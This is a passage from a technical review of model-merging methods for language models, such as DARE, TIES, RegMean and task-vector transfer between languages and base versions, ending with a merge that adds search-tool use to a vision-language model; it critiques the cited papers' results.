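A single draw can still differ greatly from the original τA. If only the changes to weights 1 and 3 survive, τA becomes (0.80, 0, 0.04, 0), and the changes to weights 2 and 4 are lost. At p = 0.9, weight 1's change is either 0 or 4.00, and there is a 66% chance that all four changes are lost. The standard deviation of an entry is its original size times √(p/(1 − p)), which is three times its size at p = 0.9 and about ten times at p = 0.99.

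Large models can tolerate this because each unit adds up thousands of inputs, so the random errors partly average out. If 4,096 changed weights push a unit's output equally in the same direction, the random error in their total is about 5% when 90% of the changes are dropped (p = 0.9) and 16% when 99% are dropped (p = 0.99). The relative error is larger if the changes push in different directions and partly cancel. In practice the averaging seems to work well. Yu and colleagues found that after dropping 90% of the changes in WizardMath-7B, a mathematics model, the similarity between its internal states and the original's stayed above 0.95, where 1 is identical. Without the rescaling, similarity fell to about 0.68.

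Dropping 99% of the changes with DARE worked for WizardMath at 70 billion parameters but not at 7 or 13 billion. The changes also have to be small, ideally under about 0.002 per weight. WizardCoder-Python-13B is a fine-tuned version of Code Llama, which is Llama 2 trained on 500 billion more tokens. When Yu and colleagues took the difference from Llama 2 instead of from Code Llama, dropping 10% of it lowered the model's score on the programming test HumanEval from 63.4% to zero. DARE may therefore fail on task vectors that span a long stretch of further training.

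DARE may also do little to reduce interference. At p = 0.9, entries from both donors survive at only 1% of weights, so the sparse vectors rarely collide. But each surviving entry is scaled up tenfold, so the expected merged update is still the ordinary sum, conflicts included. If outputs changed linearly with the weights, DARE would leave the average interference unchanged and add noise. Yu and colleagues' results with task arithmetic fit this fairly well. Merging an instruction-following model with a mathematics model, both of 13 billion parameters, gave 66.3% on the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K with or without DARE. The paper highlights a 3.18% improvement over the mathematics model alone, but the merge without DARE scored very slightly higher. DARE helped TIES much more, raising its GSM8K score for the same pair from 15.8% to 36.2%, though that is still well below the score from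 simple addition.

### Running examples through the models

Another group of methods uses calibration examples, a small set of inputs that one runs through the models to see which parameters matter for them. Fisher merging already does a version of this with gradients. RegMean, as *Knowledge Fusion By Evolving Weights of Language Models* (2024) sets out, needs only the inputs that reach each layer. Writing Xᵢ for the inputs to a layer in model i and Wᵢ for that layer's weights, it computes

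W_merged = (Σ XᵢᵀXᵢ)⁻¹ Σ XᵢᵀXᵢWᵢ

RegMean solves a least-squares problem to find the weights that bring the merged layer's outputs as close as possible to each donor's outputs on that donor's own inputs. Suppose a layer has two inputs, and donor A's examples use only input 1 while donor B's use only input 2. RegMean then takes the weights on input 1 from A and those on input 2 from B, whereas a plain average would halve both donors' changes. RegMean relies on the assumption that interference matters only along directions that real inputs use. Null-space merging applies the same idea more strictly by removing the part of an update that would change outputs on chosen inputs.

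Methods such as RegMean need suitable examples. For an agent, these would presumably have to include tool results and later turns, since opening questions alone would not show which weights matter after a failed search. RegMean also has to store a matrix of input statistics for every layer, and Yadav and colleagues put the total at about the size of the model.

### Do the elaborate methods win?

Yadav and colleagues compared five methods on seven language tasks with T5 and eight image tasks with CLIP. The scores below are average accuracy. Every method except the plain average could use validation data.

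| | T5-base | T5-large | Smaller CLIP | Larger CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuned models | 82.8 | 88.8 | 90.5 | 94.2 |
| Plain average | 65.9 | 59.6 | 65.8 | 79.6 |
| Fisher merging | 68.9 | 64.6 | 68.3 | 82.2 |
| RegMean | 71.2 | 73.2 | 71.8 | 83.7 |
| Task arithmetic | 73.2 | 73.3 | 70.1 | 84.5 |
| TIES | 73.9 | 76.9 | 73.6 | 86.0 |

TIES scores highest in every column, but still 8 to 17 points below keeping the models separate. Much of its advantage depends on merging many models. Yadav and colleagues found that both TIES and task arithmetic lost almost no performance when merging only two tasks.

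Agent merging usually involves two or three models, and with so few the ranking of methods can reverse. In Goddard and colleagues' medical merge, plain averaging scored 48.4% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, TIES 45.0%, and DARE combined with TIES 41.2%. This result comes from one pair of models, and other settings might have helped TIES. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) merged two Qwen3-8B agents trained on tasks of different difficulty. On 168 test tasks, TIES and a variant of RAM, which amplifies changes that only one donor made, finished within one task of each other. The two agents' changes agreed in sign about as often as chance would predict, so at roughly half of the weights where both still had an entry after trimming, TIES simply kept the larger of two unrelated changes. With only two donors, there is little reason to expect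 a complicated method to beat a well-chosen λ.

### Choosing the coefficients

Tuning λ can matter more than the choice of method. On the smaller CLIP model, task arithmetic scored 60.4% with λ fixed at 0.4 and 70.1% after tuning. TIES was less sensitive on that model, scoring 72.4% before tuning and 73.6% after, but on T5-base it scored about four points lower with its default settings than with tuned ones.

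The simplest way to choose a merge's settings is to test a grid of values. Matena and Raffel tried 50, while Yu and colleagues tried two values of λ and, for TIES, three trimming levels. The *Amadeus-Verbo Technical Report* (2025) gave each layer its own coefficient when it used SLERP to merge Qwen2.5 models with Portuguese versions of them. Separate coefficients for each layer create far too many combinations for a grid. *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025) used Thompson sampling, which mostly tries settings that have scored well so far but sometimes tries ones whose performance is still uncertain. *Model Merging* (2026) describes evolutionary searches, which generate many merge recipes and use validation scores to decide which to develop further.

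These searches use up some of the computation that merging saves. MergeKit can merge models on a laptop without a graphics processor, but testing the results means running them. Matena and Raffel estimated that evaluating a merged BERT model once took 5,000 times as much computation as creating it with Fisher merging's formula. They also estimated that fine-tuning took 275 times as much computation as plain merging with a single evaluation. With 50 evaluations, fine-tuning would take only about five and a half times as much.

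Choosing merge coefficients by benchmark score is a form of selection, even though nobody computes a gradient to update the weights. The scores determine which candidate is kept, so information about the benchmark gets into the finished model. For a single coefficient λ the amount is tiny, because a choice among 50 values carries at most 5.6 bits, and the search can only find skills that some mixture of the donors already has. An evolutionary search over dozens of coefficients is closer to reinforcement learning, because it scores attempts and favours the better ones. If the score is the share of customer-service jobs that the model finishes, the search selects for agentic skill, even though this selection would not appear in any training record.

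Choosing the merged model with the highest test score also inflates that score. Suppose 50 merged models all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each is tested on 100 questions. Their scores would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, and if their errors were independent, the best of the 50 would score about 80%. Models with neighbouring values of λ make many of the same mistakes, so the real inflation is smaller, but not zero. Yu and colleagues' best merged 7-billion-parameter model led its size class on a public leaderboard in January 2024 with an average of 75.49, while one of the two models merged to make it scored 75.29. Picking the best of a few equally good candidates could produce a gap that small. Retesting the chosen model on questions that weren't used to choose it corrects for this inflation.

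## Can a chat vector be moved to another language, a newer version or a different architecture?

Most of the merges described so far joined models that started from identical weights. People often want to merge models that are further apart, such as a chat model and a copy of its base trained further on billions of words of Chinese, or last year's fine-tuned model and this year's base. How much of the skill transfers depends largely on how far the recipient has moved from the base the donor started from.

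### A recipient trained on another language

Huang and colleagues compared four ways of making a Chinese chat model from the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. GPT-4 gave each model's answers to the same 80 questions a score out of ten.

| Starting model and steps | Score |
|---|---|
| Base, trained on Chinese text, plus chat vector | 7.03 |
| Base, trained on Chinese text and instructions | 6.13 |
| Base, trained on Chinese text and instructions, plus chat vector | 7.37 |
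| Chat model, trained on Chinese text and instructions | 6.46 |

The models that scored 7.37 and 6.46 combine the same components in a different order. Training the chat model on Chinese seems to have weakened some of its chat skill, and adding the chat vector at the end avoided this.

Adding the chat vector also gave the model behaviour that its Chinese training had not taught. The model trained on Chinese text and instructions gave unsafe answers to 66% of 200 prompts about insults, and adding the vector cut this to 7.5%. The Chinese instructions contained only single exchanges, but the merged model could remember a phrase from earlier in a conversation. This result is the most relevant to agents, which have to keep track of many turns, but it comes from one example conversation.

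The main failure was that some merged models answered in English. The merged model built on Chinese-LLaMA, a different 13-billion-parameter recipient, scored 7.07, as noted earlier, but answered in Chinese on only 65% of the general questions and 21% of the safety prompts. Adding only half the vector fixed the language almost completely, but it lowered the score and raised the rate of unsafe answers about insults from 2.5% to 47.5%. The merge coefficient scales the whole vector, so lowering it to reduce the habit of writing English also weakens the chat skill. The recipient with instruction training in Chinese answered in the right language with half the vector and scored as well as it did with all of it.

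Huang and colleagues also report that merging preserved the recipient's knowledge, citing a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 25.9% on a Chinese knowledge test before the merge and 26.9% after. But guessing on four-option questions gives 25%, so the model had little measurable knowledge to lose.

In *Merge and Conquer*, Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026) trained base models on about 3.5 billion tokens each of Basque, Galician, Catalan and Spanish, then merged them with the official chat versions. With task arithmetic, either the language model or the chat model can be called the donor, because both task vectors are added to the same base. A community can train a Basque model once and merge it with each new chat model built on that base.

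The merged models learned the languages fairly well. On multiple-choice tests in Basque, accuracy rose from 49.3% to 58.4% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 52.1% to 63.3% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model. A Llama 3.1 8B model trained on Basque text and English instructions together reached 61.8%.

Instruction following was less predictable. Valero and colleagues measured it with IFEval, which sets requirements that software can check, such as including a keyword or avoiding commas.

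| IFEval, % correct | Basque | Galician | Catalan | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 40.2 | 58.7 | 52.0 | 63.8 |
| Merged by averaging | 40.0 | 47.9 | 47.0 | 50.1 |
| Merged by task arithmetic | 50.7 | 35.0 | 42.1 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3 8B chat model | 54.1 | 76.0 | 74.6 | 80.7 |
| Merged by averaging | 43.4 | 63.1 | 59.5 | 66.8 |
| Merged by task arithmetic | 55.9 | 76.2 | 77.7 | 81.0 |

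The paper concludes from its main results, which use averaging, that merged models don't surpass the original chat models at following instructions. This is too pessimistic for Qwen3 8B, where task arithmetic matched or slightly beat the original in all four languages. Averaging has to scale down the chat vector to include the new language, which task arithmetic avoids by adding the vector instead. With Llama, however, task arithmetic gained 10 points in Basque and lost 24 in Galician, which is hard to explain by any difference between the two languages.

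The failure of Breadcrumbs, a method that discards both the smallest and the largest changes in a task vector, is more worrying because multiple-choice tests didn't reveal it. The Galician version of Llama 3.1 8B merged with this method scored 61.2% on those tests, slightly better than the original chat model's 60.1%. But it could no longer write Galician. Its translations into the language scored 0.19 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 26.6 for the original. An agent has to write its tool calls, so a merge could destroy its ability to act without lowering its multiple-choice scores.

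### Moving reasoning, and separating RL from SFT

A chat vector bundles together everything that happened after pre-training, usually SFT followed by some kind of RL. Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, tried to isolate the RL part. They took two public versions of Qwen2.5 that had trained on the same grade-school mathematics problems, one with SFT and one with GRPO, an RL method that compares several attempts at each problem and reinforces the better ones. Their vector is

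v = θ_GRPO − θ_SFT

Whether this isolates RL depends on where the GRPO model started. If it started from the SFT model, SFT's changes cancel and v is exactly the change that RL made. If each model started separately from the base, v = τ_GRPO − τ_SFT. Adding v to a recipient would then add the effect of RL and subtract the effect of SFT, and an improvement could come from either. *Reasoning Vectors* is unclear about where the GRPO model started. It describes that model as "further trained" on the data, which suggests the first case, but elsewhere describes the two models as differing in their final stage, SFT for one and GRPO for the other.

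Zbeeb and colleagues added v to the official Qwen2.5 Instruct models of the same size, with a merge coefficient of 1. They also tested the merged models with "Think step by step" in front of each question.

| % correct | 1.5B original | + v | + v and prompt | 7B original | + v | + v and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 45.1 | 47.7 | 50.0 | 55.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.9 | 57.1 | 59.2 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
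| SciQ (science) | 25.6 | 27.1 | 27.2 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| BigBench-Hard (logic puzzles) | 6.7 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 28.7 |

The paper's headline gains, such as 4.9 points on GSM8K, include the effect of the prompt. The original models weren't scored with the same prompt, so the vector can be credited only with the smaller gain it produces alone, 2.6 points on GSM8K. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the gains from the vector alone amount to about four problems, and each result comes from a single run. The 1.5B model improved more on BigBench-Hard, but it began close to the level of guessing. Zbeeb and colleagues noticed that the vector made answers more consistently formatted, which could account for part of that improvement.

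The choice of coefficient had a modest effect. With the prompt, the 1.5B model scored 47.2% on GSM8K at a coefficient of 0.5, 50.0% at 1 and 48.1% at 1.5. Subtracting the vector lowered the score to 33.4%, which Zbeeb and colleagues take as strong evidence that the vector contains reasoning ability. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison to a random vector of the same size, which Ilharco and colleagues included in their experiments, because any kind of damage to a model can lower its mathematics score.

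*Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (Oguchi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains with a vector that contains no RL. The researchers subtracted the weights of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of s1-32B, which had learned to reason by SFT on 1,000 worked examples. They added the difference to EZO, a Japanese model of the same family. Before the merge, EZO solved 4 of 30 competition mathematics problems in Japanese. With coefficients of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, it solved 6, 7, 10 and 10. In English, its score rose from 7 to 16, while s1-32B itself solved 14.

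The merged models' scores are probably too high. Oguchi and colleagues counted a response as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it, and described this as a temporary solution. The answers to these problems are whole numbers below 1,000, and a model that writes long chains of reasoning will mention many such numbers and may include the right one by chance. Thirty questions and one run are too few to show that the merged model reasons better than its donor, but the steady rise in scores with the coefficient suggests that the vector had a real effect.

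### A newer version of the same base

When a developer releases a new base model, everyone who fine-tuned the old one has to decide whether to repeat the work. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tried to transfer the old fine-tuning instead. They subtracted the weights of Llama 3.0 8B from those of its Instruct version and added the difference to the Llama 3.1 8B base.

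| % correct | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6 | 19.3 | 21.9 | 66.8 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base + 3.0 vector | 79.8 | 29.9 | 32.6 | 65.1 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct (donor) | 81.1 | 28.8 | 31.5 | 64.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5 | 50.3 | 31.3 | 72.9 | 80.5 |

On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the merge gained 10.7 points and scored 1.3 points higher than the official Llama 3.1 Instruct. This is the most favorable comparison available. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the merged model scored 20 points lower than the official one. Its scores are close to the donor's on every test except IFEval, so the merge did little more than move the old post-training to the new base.

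The size of the gain over the base model is also a poor measure of what the merge transferred. *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same merge as Lin and colleagues, made from the same public models. The merged models scored similarly on GPQA, 30.6% against Lin and colleagues' 32.6%, but the base model scored 6.3% instead of 21.9%, so the gain was 24.3 points instead of 10.7. GPQA questions have four options, so both base scores are below the 25% expected from guessing. Much of the gain may therefore be the ability to give an answer in the expected format. Comparing the merged model with its donor avoids this problem.

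Lin and colleagues also added the Llama 3.1 vector to the older Llama 3.0 base, which raised the base's MATH score from 17.3% to 44.7%. Llama 3.0's own Instruct version scored only 28.8%. So the newer model's advantage in mathematics came mostly from post-training, and the vector transferred most of that advantage to the older base.

These transfers may work partly because post-training changed both versions in much the same way. Cao and colleagues found that the two Instruct models' task vectors point in notably similar directions, which they attribute to shared training data. If the old vector resembles the one that fine-tuning the new base would produce, adding it to that base should give roughly the same model.

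Lin and colleagues' experiments with Tülu 3 are a cleaner test of whether the effects of RL transfer between versions. Tülu 3's developers built it from Llama 3.1 8B and published the weights after each stage: SFT, then DPO (training on pairs of better and worse answers), then RL on problems with checkable answers. Lin and colleagues subtracted the Llama 3.1 base from each checkpoint and added the resulting vector to the Llama 3.0 base. Each vector includes the changes from earlier stages, so the DPO and RL merges differ by exactly the weight change that RL made.

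| GSM8K, % correct | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Tülu 3 on Llama 3.1 | 76.2 | 84.1 | 87.9 |
| Vector moved to Llama 3.0 | 71.8 | 81.1 | 85.1 |

RL added 3.8 points in the original and 4.0 points after the transfer. On MATH, it added one point in the original but lowered the score by half a point after the transfer, so the evidence is encouraging but limited.

Lin and colleagues also learned when transfer fails, using five published checkpoints from the middle of pre-training of OLMo 2 7B, an open model. Checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 came after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps on general web text. Checkpoints 4 and 5 came 6,000 and 12,000 steps into a second stage, which used higher-quality and more technical text. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and added each resulting vector to the other four checkpoints.

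| GSM8K, % correct | Recipient 1 | Recipient 2 | Recipient 3 | Recipient 4 | Recipient 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Vector from 1 | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| Vector from 2 | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| Vector from 3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| Vector from 4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| Vector from 5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
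| Direct fine-tuning | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

Transferring the vector between the adjacent checkpoints 4 and 5 worked about as well as direct fine-tuning. But adding the vector from the much earlier checkpoint 2 to checkpoint 5 cut the score from 65.5% to 17.3%, even though the vector was meant to teach mathematics.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to linear mode connectivity, the absence of a loss barrier on the straight line between two models. They also argue that a base has to be fairly capable before it can use a transferred vector. The connectivity explanation is plausible, but they infer it from the pattern of scores and didn't measure the loss along those lines. Connectivity is also the same in both directions, so it can't explain why the vector from checkpoint 3 raised checkpoint 5's score by about five points while the vector from checkpoint 5 did nothing for checkpoint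 3. The number of training steps between two checkpoints doesn't reliably predict whether a vector will transfer. Checkpoints 2 and 3 are 329,000 steps apart, and the vector from each raised the other's score. Checkpoints 3 and 4 are only 6,000 steps apart, yet the vector from 4 slightly lowered 3's score. The change of training data between the two stages probably matters more than the number of steps.

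How well a chat vector transfers to a distant base also depends on the skill. When Lin and colleagues added the official OLMo 2 Instruct vector to checkpoint 3, the IFEval score rose from 15.7% to 68.3%, not far below the official model's 75.6%. The GSM8K score rose only from 24.4% to 40.2%, while the official model scored 85.3%. Following instructions seems to depend less on the base model than mathematics does. For agents, this suggests that the form of a tool call might transfer to a weak or distant recipient more easily than the ability to solve the problem the tool is for, although Lin and colleagues did not test this.

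Failed merges were still useful starting points for training. Adding the vector from checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 5 gave a model that scored 19.6%, but fine-tuning this model raised its score to 78.6%, slightly higher than the score from fine-tuning checkpoint 5 directly.

### Models pre-trained separately

Re-basin methods try to make separately pre-trained models mergeable by matching up their units, which are in different orders. Rinaldi and colleagues apply this idea to task vectors, reordering the vector to match the recipient model before adding it.

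In the small networks P and Q from earlier, Q's unit 2 does the same job as P's unit 1. Matching the units first therefore means adding the change in P's unit 1 to Q's unit 2 instead of Q's unit 1. Q's output for x = 2 then rises from 6 to 8, as P's does, and its output for x = −2 stays at 10.

Transformers make the matching harder because their attention layers consist of several heads, which work in parallel and each have their own block of weights. If the procedure moves a unit from one head to another, the reordered model no longer computes the same thing. Rinaldi and colleagues avoid this in several steps:

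1. Compare every head in one model with every head in the same layer of the other. The comparison uses singular values, which summarise how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs and don't depend on the order of its rows and columns.
2. Pair up the heads so that the total difference is as small as possible.
3. Within each pair, reorder the units so that the weights line up as closely as possible.
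4. Reorder the remaining layers too, and adjust the shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past it, so that the numbers added together at each point still correspond.
5. Apply the same reordering to the task vector and add it to the recipient.

None of this needs training data. They tested it on two CLIP models with the same architecture and different pre-training data.

| Image task | Recipient, % correct | Vector added directly | Vector reordered first |
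|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | 49.0 | −7.6 | +5.0 |
| Textures | 47.5 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Traffic signs | 43.4 | −5.4 | +1.1 |
| House numbers | 46.0 | −22.0 | +3.6 |

Reordering prevented the damage, but the gains were small. Except on textures, the fine-tuned donors scored above 95%, so the recipient gained at most about a tenth of the improvement fine-tuning could have given it. This is much worse than the toy example, where P and Q are exact copies in different orders. Two real networks trained on different data learn somewhat different features, and reordering can't match a donor feature to one the recipient doesn't have.

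Rinaldi and colleagues also tested text classification with CLIP's text encoders and gained 2.5 to 6.5 points, but from starting scores of 41% to 55% on tasks that mostly have two possible answers. None of their models generated text, and going from a five-point gain on satellite photographs to a working agent is a very large extrapolation. Current language models also have features that restrict which units a procedure can swap. In Llama 3 and Qwen3, for example, several heads share some of their weights, so the matching would have to keep those heads together. The amount of computation wouldn't be an obstacle. It grows with the number of layers times the cube of the model's width, which comes to a few trillion operations for an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

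### What has to match

Zbeeb and colleagues list three requirements for a transfer: the same architecture, a compatible tokenizer, and ideally descent from the same pre-trained checkpoint. The first is strict because each weight in the task vector is added to a corresponding weight in the target model. An 8-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter model have matrices of different sizes, so their weights can't be added or subtracted, even after reordering. Valero and colleagues therefore had to train separate Basque models for the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen3.

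A tokenizer splits text into tokens and assigns each a number. The model's input and output layers each have one row of weights per token. If two models' tokenizers have vocabularies of different sizes, these layers also differ in size and can't be added directly. Vocabularies of the same size but in a different order are more dangerous, because the addition runs without an error but applies one token's change to another.

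Leaving the input and output layers out of the merge can work when the models have different vocabularies. Huang and colleagues did this with Breeze, a 7-billion-parameter model made by training Mistral further on Traditional Chinese with a different vocabulary. Adding half of Mistral's chat vector to the other layers gave a score of 7.77, compared with 7.34 for Breeze's official chat version. The inner layers still matched because Breeze descends from Mistral, so this doesn't show that models with unrelated tokenizers can be merged. Many models also mark the start of a tool call with a special token. If the donor learned to use that token through changes in the input and output layers, leaving them out could lose part of the agentic skill.

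The chat template can cause problems even when every matrix fits. A template is the fixed layout in which software presents a conversation to the model, including where each turn starts and how the available tools are listed. It isn't part of the weights, so merging can't combine two templates, and whoever runs the merged model has to pick one. A donor that learned to call tools in one layout may do so less reliably in another. None of these studies tested this directly, but Huang and colleagues found that adding a system prompt (general instructions placed before the user's question) lowered the score of their Traditional Chinese model with the chat vector from 7.03 to 6.04. A fair test of a merged agent would try both parents' templates before concluding that the skill didn't transfer.

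### Which studies measured tool use?

Of the researchers cited in this section, only Cao and colleagues measured tool use. They added the Llama 3 vector to the Llama 3.1 base at two model sizes and tested the resulting models on BFCL and API-Bank, another test of tool calls.

| % correct | BFCL, 8B | API-Bank, 8B | BFCL, 70B | API-Bank, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | – | 24.8 | – | 13.3 |
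| Llama 3.1 base + Llama 3 vector | 60.9 | 51.9 | 77.7 | 82.9 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (donor) | 60.1 | 48.9 | 76.8 | 85.2 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 67.9 | 82.1 | 77.9 | 90.0 |

The merged models called tools about as well as their donors, scoring within three points of them on every test. This is good evidence that tool calling can move to a newer base, even in a model of 70 billion parameters, which is much larger than those in most merging experiments. The donor's skill again limited the merged model's. At 8 billion parameters, the official Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 30 points higher than the merged model on API-Bank, because Meta had improved its post-training since Llama 3 and the old vector lacks those improvements.

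These scores mostly measure tool calls rather than completed tasks. Cao and colleagues report one overall BFCL score per model, which doesn't separate formatting a call correctly from recognizing when not to make one, and they ran no task-completion benchmark such as Tau2.

The result means that a chat vector can transfer tool calling even when no one wants it to. Meta's general post-training taught Llama 3 to call tools as well as converse, so someone who adds the whole vector only to get a model that converses well in another language may also get one that can call tools.

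## Can merging turn a model that does not use tools into one that does?

Cao and colleagues added a chat vector to a base model that had no specialist skill to preserve. Merging is harder when the recipient is already good at something else, such as reading images or proving theorems, and has to keep that skill while gaining the ability to use tools.

In *AgentMerge*, a 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper, Thakkar, Boisvert and colleagues made an early attempt to combine agent training with other skills. They fine-tuned small open models to imitate successful sessions by stronger ones, but this did not consistently improve task performance, and it caused forgetting and weaker reasoning. They then tried merging with "agentic vectors", and report that this reduced the forgetting and helped the models generalise. Because they aimed to limit the damage from agent training, their work doesn't establish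 whether merging can give tool use to a model that never had such training.

### Putting a text search agent into a vision-language model

*Securing the Floor and Raising the Ceiling* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest test so far. The donor was Search-R1, a text-only model trained with RL to answer questions by writing search queries and reading the results. The recipient was Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba that answers questions about images.

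A vision-language model like this one has a vision encoder, which turns an image into lists of numbers, a projector, which converts those lists into a form that a language model can take as input, and the language model itself. The language model inside Qwen-VL descends from Qwen2.5-7B, and so does Search-R1, so their weights correspond. Wang and colleagues left the encoder and projector alone and merged only the language part:

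θ_merged = θ_base + 0.7 τ_VL + 0.3 τ_search

The two coefficients add up to 1, so the base cancels out and the merged model is a weighted average of its parents:

θ_merged = 0.7 θ_VL + 0.3 θ_search

It therefore lies on the straight line between them, which is the case that research on linear mode connectivity covers. Wang and colleagues chose the coefficients from 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, but don't say which questions they used to compare them.

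They also introduced a method of their own, Optimal Brain Merging (OBM). Like TIES, it trims each task vector and then settles conflicts of direction, but it ranks changes by their estimated effect on the model instead of by their size. The saliency score of entry i in a task vector is

sᵢ = ½ hᵢ τᵢ²

Here hᵢ is the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast its slope changes as that weight changes. Computing the true curvature for 7 billion weights would take too long, so OBM uses the squared error in each layer's output as a stand-in for the loss. With that substitution, hᵢ is twice the sum of the squares of the inputs that the weight multiplies, and the score reduces to

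sᵢ = τᵢ² × Σ xᵢ²

Wang and colleagues collected the inputs x by running 128 text questions through Search-R1 and 128 image questions through Qwen-VL, without computing gradients. Suppose that training changed one weight by 0.4 and another by 0.1, and that the squared inputs sum to 1 for the first weight and 100 for the second. Their scores are 0.16 and 1. TIES would rank the first change higher because it is larger, while OBM ranks the second higher because that weight receives much larger inputs. OBM then keeps the top 70% of entries in each task vector. Where the two donors' remaining changes have opposite signs, it follows the one with the higher score.

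### Many more searches, a few more right answers

Wang and colleagues gave every model that could search the same two tools, a text search and an image search that finds web pages with similar pictures. The table shows the results for MMSearch, whose questions cover 2024 news and obscure facts and are all supposed to require searching. The percentages fit a test of 171 questions, so the last column converts accuracy into a number of correct answers.

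| Model | Text search used, % | Image search used, % | Accuracy, % | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL, answering directly | 0 | 0 | 8.8 | 15 |
| Qwen-VL, prompted to search when needed | 45.0 | 16.4 | 10.5 | 18 |
| Merged by task arithmetic | 64.9 | 15.2 | 13.5 | 23 |
| Merged by TIES | 49.1 | 4.1 | 9.9 | 17 |
| Merged by DARE | 32.2 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 7 |
| Merged by OBM | 78.9 | 21.6 | 13.5 | 23 |
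| Qwen-VL in a fixed search routine | 100 | 100 | 21.6 | 37 |
| Qwen-VL trained with RL (MMSearch-R1) | 67.3 | 86.5 | 24.6 | 42 |

The OBM merge ran a text search on 58 more questions than the prompted model and got five more right. It also searched on 24 more questions than the task arithmetic merge but was no more accurate. A difference of five questions out of 171 could be due to chance. Even the RL-trained agent's 24.6% is low by current standards. *OneSearch-VL* (2026) reports that a trained 8-billion-parameter agent averages 58.3 on seven benchmarks of research from single images, including MMSearch, although that average isn't directly comparable with these scores.

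The other three test sets give a better idea of what the merge achieved.

| Accuracy, % | FVQA-test | InfoSeek | LiveVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 15.9 | 17.9 | 12.4 |
| Prompted to search when needed | 15.6 | 19.5 | 7.7 |
| Merged by task arithmetic | 21.5 | 22.9 | 10.9 |
| Merged by TIES | 15.0 | 15.1 | 11.9 |
| Merged by DARE | 10.1 | 10.7 | 5.5 |
| Merged by OBM | 20.7 | 19.7 | 11.4 |
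| Fixed search routine | 24.8 | 21.3 | 13.7 |
| Trained with RL | 29.4 | 34.6 | 15.6 |

The FVQA-test scores are consistent with a set of 1,800 questions, which would mean the task arithmetic merge got about 106 more right than the prompted model, too many to be due to chance. On InfoSeek, the merge also beat the fixed routine, which always runs both searches. But on LiveVQA, which asks about recent news, Qwen-VL answering directly scored higher than any of the merged models using search. Averaged over all four sets, task arithmetic closed about 30% of the gap between the prompted model and the RL-trained one, and OBM closed about 23%.

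DARE scored below direct answering on all four sets, and TIES did on three. Wang and colleagues blame DARE's random dropping, which they think breaks the delicate fit between the language model and the vision encoder. But the update may instead have been too large. They fixed the merge coefficient at 1 for DARE and kept 90% of the changes, which comes close to adding both task vectors in full, whereas task arithmetic added 70% of one and 30% of the other. They didn't try task arithmetic with both coefficients at 1, which would have distinguished the two explanations. The comparison between OBM and TIES is fairer, since both used a coefficient of 1 and kept 70% of the changes. OBM was clearly more accurate on three of the four sets, so ranking changes by saliency probably did help.

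### Did the skill transfer, or only the habit?

Wang and colleagues conclude that merging transfers search "instincts". Their best evidence, which they don't emphasize, is the increase in image searches. Search-R1 is a text model with no image search tool, yet the task arithmetic merge used image search on 35.6% of InfoSeek questions, compared with 11.9% for the prompted model. The rate also more than doubled on FVQA-test and LiveVQA. Copying only a habit of writing text queries would not explain these increases.

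However, the prompted and merged models got different prompts. Both prompts told the model to put its reasoning and searches inside labelled tags, but the merged models' prompt used the tag names that Search-R1 had learned during training. Wang and colleagues don't report a test of the unmerged Qwen-VL with Search-R1's tags, so some of the increase in searching could come from the prompt's wording. The wording is unlikely to explain all of it, because the DARE and OBM merges shared a prompt but had text search rates of 32% and 79% on MMSearch.

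The new tags may also have made image search harder to use. The original prompt has separate tags for text search and image search. The changed prompt uses one tag for both, and the model calls image search by writing an image marker where Search-R1 had learned to write a query. This might partly explain why the merged models rely so heavily on text.

That reliance on text probably lowered their MMSearch scores considerably. It is hard to write a text query about a person in a photograph without knowing who the person is. The fixed routine therefore runs an image search first, then has the model write a text query from the results. The unmerged Qwen-VL got 37 questions right this way, 14 more than the best merges, so it could already use search results well when it had the right ones. The merged models were poor at choosing which searches to run. RL taught this much better than merging did,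 and the RL-trained agent ran an image search on 86.5% of the questions.

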